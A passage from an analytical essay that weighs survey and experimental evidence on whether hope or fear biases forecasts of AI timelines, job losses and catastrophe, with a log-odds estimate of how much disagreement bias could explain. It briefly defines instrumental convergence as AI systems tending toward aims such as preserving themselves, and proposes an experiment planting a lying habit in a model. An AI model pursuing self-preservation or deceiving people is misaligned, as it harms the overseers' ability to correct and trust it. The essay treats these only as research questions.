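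These forecasts were far too late. If researchers had wanted AI to arrive soon, and that wish had moved their dates, the dates should have been too early. The errors fit a reluctance to face an uncomfortable future better than they fit hype, but they fit caution just as well.

von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, had taken a precaution against talking himself into either view. He had heard well-informed people say that superintelligence was a few years away and others say that language models were close to a ceiling. Before forming an opinion, he wanted to see a model make progress on a problem that he knew from experience to be hard. So he challenged the AI companies to attempt a calculation from his old subfield, and Anthropic's model Claude managed it about a month later. Because he chose the test before he knew the result, he couldn't easily decide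 afterwards that it had been an easy one.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 makes possible a check that AI Impacts once proposed, which was to see whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The institute's three groups line up that way:

| Group | Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Even odds of AI doing 8-hour software tasks at 80% success |
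|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| AI experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows the same link. In it, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the US public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, and the experts also expect far faster adoption of AI than the public does.

Three groups make a weak test, though, and the groups differ in what they know as well as in what they like. Someone who hasn't followed AI closely may expect slow progress because she hasn't seen the recent results, and she may dislike AI because of what she has seen, such as faked videos. The comparison between the top two rows is more interesting. Superforecasters don't generally earn their living from AI, while the experts include AI scientists and industry leaders. If a stake in the technology made people expect it sooner, the experts should be ahead,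 and they are two years behind. They are also three years behind on AGI, at 2050 against 2047. (The panel of experts also includes economists and policy researchers, who have less of a stake.)

The three-year gap between the two groups' AGI dates is weak evidence for or against bias. Both groups thought it 80% likely that AGI would arrive this century, and the dates apply only if it does. The gap is also small compared with each group's uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would come by 2065.

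The question is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date than her own estimate for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel's first results, after a commentator called titotal explained that the report had misdescribed answers to questions of this type.

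### The gap between Anthropic and the public

In October 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger gap in *The AI expectations gap*. They asked US adults and staff at Anthropic mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

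Anthropic's staff have a financial stake in fast progress, and many have built their careers on the belief that it will come. They also have inside knowledge. They work beside the agents that Wilmers and colleagues counted, and 59% of them say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less when they use AI, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. And they are a selected group, because someone who thought AI was about to stall would be less likely to take a job there.

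The laboratory results give a rough idea of how much the stake might explain on its own. Among the public, 39% expect the discovery. In the pooled card games, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds that people would predict it by 2.26, which would raise 39% to 59%. In the races between evenly matched toy cars, the factor was about 4, which would raise it to 72%. Reaching the 91% found among Anthropic's staff would take a factor of nearly 16. So even if working at Anthropic biased people as strongly as the toy-car races did, most of the staff's extra odds would have to come from knowledge, selection or something that no experiment has measured, such as a wish that affects many small judgments over several years.

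The survey found that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. This doesn't rule out desirability bias among staff, because anyone can check a claim about today's models within minutes, but nobody can check a claim about 2030. If wishes influence beliefs only where evidence is lacking, they could distort staff's forecasts without changing their views of current models. The same pattern would appear if staff had better information about the pace of improvement.

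Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. Employees reasoning towards a comfortable conclusion might have broken the link by predicting that AI would do most of their work and that everyone would keep their jobs. They didn't, so any bias probably lies in their expectations of what AI will be able to do, not in how they reason from those expectations.

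According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's economists ran each person's answers through their model of the economy, and the median result was US growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Some of the surveyed Americans who use AI at work report time savings as large as staff do, but very few of them can own Anthropic shares. If about nine in ten of this group also expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, then experience with the tools accounts for most of the gap. If they answer like the rest of the public, then the financial stake, the selection of staff, and whatever employees know that outsiders don't become likelier explanations. The comparison is imperfect because people estimate their own time savings, and those who want the product to matter may remember the time it saved better than the time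 they spent correcting its mistakes.

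## Do estimates of harm from AI follow hope or fear?

Some forecasters would welcome the early arrival of advanced AI and others would not, so it is hard to infer what they want from their timelines. Estimates of harm are easier to interpret, because hardly anyone wants to lose a job or die in a catastrophe. Wishful thinking should make these estimates too low, and dread should make them too high. But nobody knows the true figures, so researchers have mostly looked for indirect signs of bias, such as whether people expect the kinds of AI they would like.

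### Liking a future and expecting it

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) collected the broadest data on this question in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 Germans from a commercial panel, chosen to resemble the country's population, and 119 academic AI experts, most of them living in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, from AI improving our health to AI destroying humanity, and showed each person 15 at random. Participants rated on six-point scales how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true (its "value"). The researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100 to +100, so a likelihood of 25 is not a 25% probability.

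| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Average risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Average benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Average value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Correlation of likelihood with value, across people | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of likelihood with value, across scenarios | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The researchers averaged each person's 15 likelihood ratings and 15 value ratings, then correlated the two averages across people. Experts who rated their scenarios more positively also tended to rate them as more likely (r = 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54). Differences in experts' value ratings were associated with about 15% of the variation in their likelihood ratings (0.39 squared). Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, which is consistent with zero. Wishful thinking would produce a correlation like the experts', but so would several other things.

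Some people mark the high end of every scale, whatever the question. That habit would make ratings of likelihood and value rise together, but it would also make risk and value rise together, and the experts' ratings of risk and value were negatively correlated (r = −0.42). The panel members, who earned about a euro for a ten-minute survey, had at least as much reason to answer carelessly as the academics did, but their ratings showed no link between likelihood and value. It is harder to rule out that people who feel warmly about AI mark whichever end of a scale seems to favor it, and "will happen" may seem the favorable end.

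The random choice of scenarios also contributes a little to the correlation of 0.39. An expert who happened to get AI improving our health and AI helping with her tasks would rate her set as likely and good, while one who got AI destroying humanity and AI seeing humans as a threat would rate hers as unlikely and bad. These differences would create a correlation even if all the experts agreed about every scenario. In a rough calculation from the published averages, chance would typically shift an expert's average by about 9 points on either scale, while the experts' averages must have varied by at least 15 points and probably by nearer 30. This suggests that the random choice accounts for at most about a fifth of the correlation.

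Reverse causation is a more serious alternative explanation. An expert who is sure that AI will soon diagnose patients may come to accept the idea. Her opinion of AI's abilities could also affect both answers. If she thinks AI is becoming good at diagnosis, she will expect AI diagnosis sooner and also think better of it. People answering the value question were told to assume that the scenario had come true, but not how well the AI worked. There is less sign that members of the public come to favour what they expect. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the German answers alone and found that perceived risks and benefits explained 96% of the differences in value between scenarios, and that likelihood had no significant relation to value.

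Averaging each person's ratings also hides whether experts expected the particular scenarios they liked. A better analysis would subtract the other experts' average rating for each scenario, then compare each expert's ratings only with her own ratings of other scenarios. That would remove the effects of which scenarios she was given, how she uses the scale and how enthusiastic she is in general. It would not rule out reverse causation, in which expecting a scenario makes her like it. The data are public, so anyone could run this analysis.

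On individual scenarios, experts were willing to predict outcomes they disliked. They rated criminals misusing AI as both the most likely scenario (90.5) and the worst (−92.1). They also thought AI was likely to supervise our private lives (61.1), which they disliked (−66.7).

The public thought the gravest scenarios were more likely than the experts did. People leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI (18.1, against −24.2 for experts). They thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but rated this much more likely than the experts did (−19.8 against −76.0). Dread or knowing less about AI could explain this. But the public also rated the destruction of humanity (−43.4) as slightly less bad than AI knowing everything about them (−47.0), so many people probably weren't picturing the scenarios literally.

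Feelings may still affect the public's expectations, despite the correlation of 0.04 between expectation and value. People who saw more risk in AI expected slightly more of the scenarios to happen (r = 0.21), and so did people who saw more benefit (r = 0.14). Hope could have raised some respondents' expectations and fear could have raised others', with the two effects cancelling out in the correlation with value.

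### Other people's jobs and one's own

Experts and the public both thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs (56.5 and 45.7, respectively) but unlikely to threaten their own careers (−28.0 and −17.8). This looks like the familiar tendency to think that misfortune happens to other people.

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, examined a similar gap among about 5,100 US workers in a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey. While 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford argues that nobody can call this gap a bias without knowing how exposed each worker is. Both answers could be correct, because if AI transformed the work of 40% of people, most people would call that a major impact on workers generally.

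Ford therefore looked at how the gap changes with experience. People who have seen AI make mistakes can use them as reassurance that it will never do their jobs, so motivated reasoning predicts a wider gap among heavy users. He found a narrower one. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of lighter users. He concludes that using AI makes the risk feel real. But Pew asked about "impact", not harm, and heavy users might welcome the impact. They may also have jobs that AI will change more, as Ford acknowledges.

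Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. From the second round onwards, they asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Individual answers varied widely. Among non-users, 53% put the risk below 5%, while one in ten users put it above 50%.

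Fear also rose with hours of use. Among workers in the same broad occupation and of similar age, education, sex and race, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. Users with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Heavy and light users presumably want to keep their jobs about equally, so differences in that wish can't explain the pattern. Hartley and colleagues think that people learn what AI can do by watching it do the central parts of their work. Other possible explanations are that people whose work AI does well use it more, or that worried employees practise with it to stay employable.

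It is too early to say whether 20% is too high. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in job advertisements or rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and they say the fears have not been borne out. But their advertisement data end in February 2025 and their layoff data in November 2025. Workers who don't use AI were first asked the question in March 2026, so their two years run until March 2028. The researchers say their data can't show whether workers are foreseeing losses or misreading their own experience.

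A 2024 New York Fed survey gives another reason to suspect that the estimates are high. Workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%, which would be about 24% over two years. For the AI estimates to fit that figure, AI would have to cause most of the job losses that workers expect. People may give a higher number when asked about one frightening cause alone than when it appears in a full list of causes. If so, they are overestimating a harm that they want to avoid, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

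Another survey seems to show much less fear. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2025) reports that only 5% of workers surveyed in December 2024 said AI would cost them their job, although 21% of respondents expected AI to make them worse off financially within one to five years. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing their job to AI would not say that it will happen, so the two surveys may have found much the same beliefs. They were also more than a year apart, and AI improved a great deal in between.

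In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to make the threat from AI feel nearer by varying when it would arrive, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They gave 2,440 US adults a passage about AI that could replace workers in many professions, with an arrival date randomly set to 2026, 2030, 2060 or left out. Only the 2060 group worried significantly more about losing jobs than the group that saw no date. If worry grew as a threat approached, the 2026 group should have been the most worried.

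Perhaps people found a threat two years away too unpleasant to accept, as the theory of painful beliefs would suggest. Menon and Zhang's simpler explanation is that 2060 sounded more credible. The result could also be noise, since a significant result in one group and not in the others doesn't prove that the groups differ. In any case, a frightening date had little effect on people's worry, and almost none on their support for government help such as retraining or a basic income.

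### Catastrophe estimates among people who know more

If ignorance makes people more hopeful or more fearful, people who have thought hard about AI's dangers should give different estimates from people who haven't. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They also asked the researchers to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

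Of the 621 respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, 68% gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance. Of the 1,113 who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, 41% did. For an extremely bad outcome, the shares were 34% of the first group and 71% of the second. This could be because thinking about AI makes people much more afraid of it, or because frightened people think about it more. Grace and colleagues mention the second possibility, a selection effect.

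These numbers conflict with others in the same paper. Elsewhere, the paper gives the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome as 5% among those who had thought more. At least half of them must then have said 5% or less, so 71% can't have said more than 10%. The median for an extremely good outcome was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less, the reverse of what the 68% and 41% imply. Across all the researchers, only 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. The safest evidence comes from a separate question about extinction, where the median was 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

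About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. These answers fit poorly with the idea that one general feeling about AI raises estimates of benefit and lowers estimates of harm, or the reverse.

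The wording of the extinction question affected answers about as much as how much thought respondents had given the subject. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause may frighten people more, or it may remind them of a possibility they had overlooked.

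Each side can point to evidence that the other is badly informed. In the same survey, 55% of the researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that the sceptics may be the ones who lack knowledge. He surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their knowledge of AI safety, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves.

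Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The gap was wider on whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of those less familiar.

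Field thinks some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who find the danger plausible are the most likely to learn its vocabulary. About 9% of his sample were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded his study, and they probably account for some of the link between familiarity and concern. The vocabulary also comes from people who argue that AI is dangerous, so knowing it may reflect the one-sided exposure that Sempere complained of. A test of familiarity with the best objections to AI risk might have made the worried experts look uninformed.

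Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid and emotional account of the near future, and a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None had a clear effect on people's opinions. This is some evidence that a single frightening story doesn't raise people's estimates, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect.

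### Two camps that talked for months

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists spent June to October forecasting long-term risks to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about ten times the median superforecaster's.

Later events haven't shown which group to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. If dread had badly distorted the specialists' judgment in general, they should have been less accurate. But the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and a bias might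 appear only in forecasts that nobody can check for decades.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The 11 "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than it would be between typical specialists and superforecasters.

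According to Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), neither side changed its mind much after hearing the other's case. They disagreed mainly about AI's long-term future and who has the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a claim of human extinction needs very strong evidence will start with a tiny probability, while someone who thinks machines smarter than us are dangerous until proved safe will start with a large one. An argument with gaps then changes neither estimate much.

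This result rules out the explanation that each side simply hadn't heard the other's arguments, but it doesn't show whether motives play a part. A specialist whose career depends on AI being dangerous could be resisting arguments that the risk is low, and a superforecaster with a reputation for sober judgment could be resisting arguments that it is high. But people without any such motive would also have kept disagreeing if they gave the same evidence different weight. Little and Nunnari pointed out that a starting probability that came from a wish looks the same as one that didn't.

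### Wanting AI and thinking it controllable

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether wanting advanced AI makes people think alignment is easier. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 57% of the researchers rated alignment as harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but the report does not compare those ratings with what each researcher hoped AI would bring.

Field comes closest to answering this question. He asked experts when we should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He also asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Experts who wanted it built soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. This gap is large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of everyone's answers.

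The obvious explanation is that people's opinions about control determine what they want. Someone who thinks they can switch a dangerous machine off has less reason to oppose building it, whatever their hopes. In laboratory experiments on contests, wanting an outcome raised judgments of its likelihood by 0.20 standard deviations, which would produce a gap of only about a quarter of a point here. The rest of the gap would need another cause, or a much stronger bias than the experiments found.

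Researchers could test for desirability bias directly by planting a fault in an AI model, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and asking alignment specialists how likely a new training method is to remove it. A coin toss would decide whether each specialist earned money if the method succeeded or if it failed. This would measure how a small prize affects judgment of one technique, but it would be weaker evidence about someone who has staked her career on alignment being solvable.

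### How much of the disagreement could bias explain?

The laboratory figure allows a rough estimate for catastrophe forecasts. Suppose two equal groups of forecasters differ only in what they want, and this difference puts one group's average forecast 0.20 standard deviations above the other's. Each group's average is 0.10 from the overall average, so the difference in desires adds 0.10², or 0.01, to a variance of 1 from all other causes. It therefore explains 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%, of the variance in forecasts.

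The effect of this bias on a percentage can be calculated using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20. Suppose that the log-odds of forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of a group centred on 10% would answer between 2% and 33%. A bias of 0.20 standard deviations would then raise the log-odds by 0.30, from −2.20 to −1.90, which is a probability of 13%.

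AI researchers' real estimates are more spread out than that. On the general extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle half of answers spanning 19 percentage points. People like round numbers, so that range probably runs from about 1% to 20%, a difference of 3.2 in log-odds. If the answers follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, their standard deviation is about 2.4. The table shows how biases of different sizes would change a 10% estimate.

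| Size of bias, in standard deviations | Variance explained | 10% becomes, if the spread is 1.5 | 10% becomes, if the spread is 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (pooled contests, likelihood judgments) | 1% | 13% | 15% |
| 0.52 (the same contests, unweighted average) | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| 1.11 (toy cars and robots, yes-or-no predictions) | 24% | 37% | 61% |

The last row is there as an extreme, since it comes from either-or predictions and not from probabilities.

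Each of these biases is far too small to produce the gap between 20% and 0.12%. Those odds differ by a factor of about 200, or 5.3 in log-odds, and a shift of 0.30 to 0.48 covers 6% to 9% of that. The tenfold gap between the tournament's median superforecaster and median specialist is 2.4 in log-odds, and the same shift covers 13% to 20% of it.

The calculation assumes that an effect from contests with small prizes carries over to human extinction. It also assumes that the bias grows in proportion to how much forecasters disagree, which nobody has tested. If a wish instead moves estimates by a fixed amount, the bias matters less for AI, where forecasts are more spread out. The calculation also treats forecasters as two groups with opposite wishes, though nearly all of them want humanity to survive. If that shared wish lowered every answer by 0.30, the median researcher, who says 5%, would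 otherwise have said between 6% and 7%, and the gap between the two groups would be the same.

Finally, the calculation assumes the bias occurs only once. People who argue about AI for years may make many small biased judgments, like the 12% errors that multiply in the hope-and-interest view. For two people's odds to differ by a factor of 200, one of them would need to make 47 such errors in the same direction, or each would need to make about 24, with one person's errors raising the odds and the other's lowering them. Someone who has followed the subject for ten years has made more than 47 judgments about it, but nobody has measured whether the errors in those judgments add up or cancel out.
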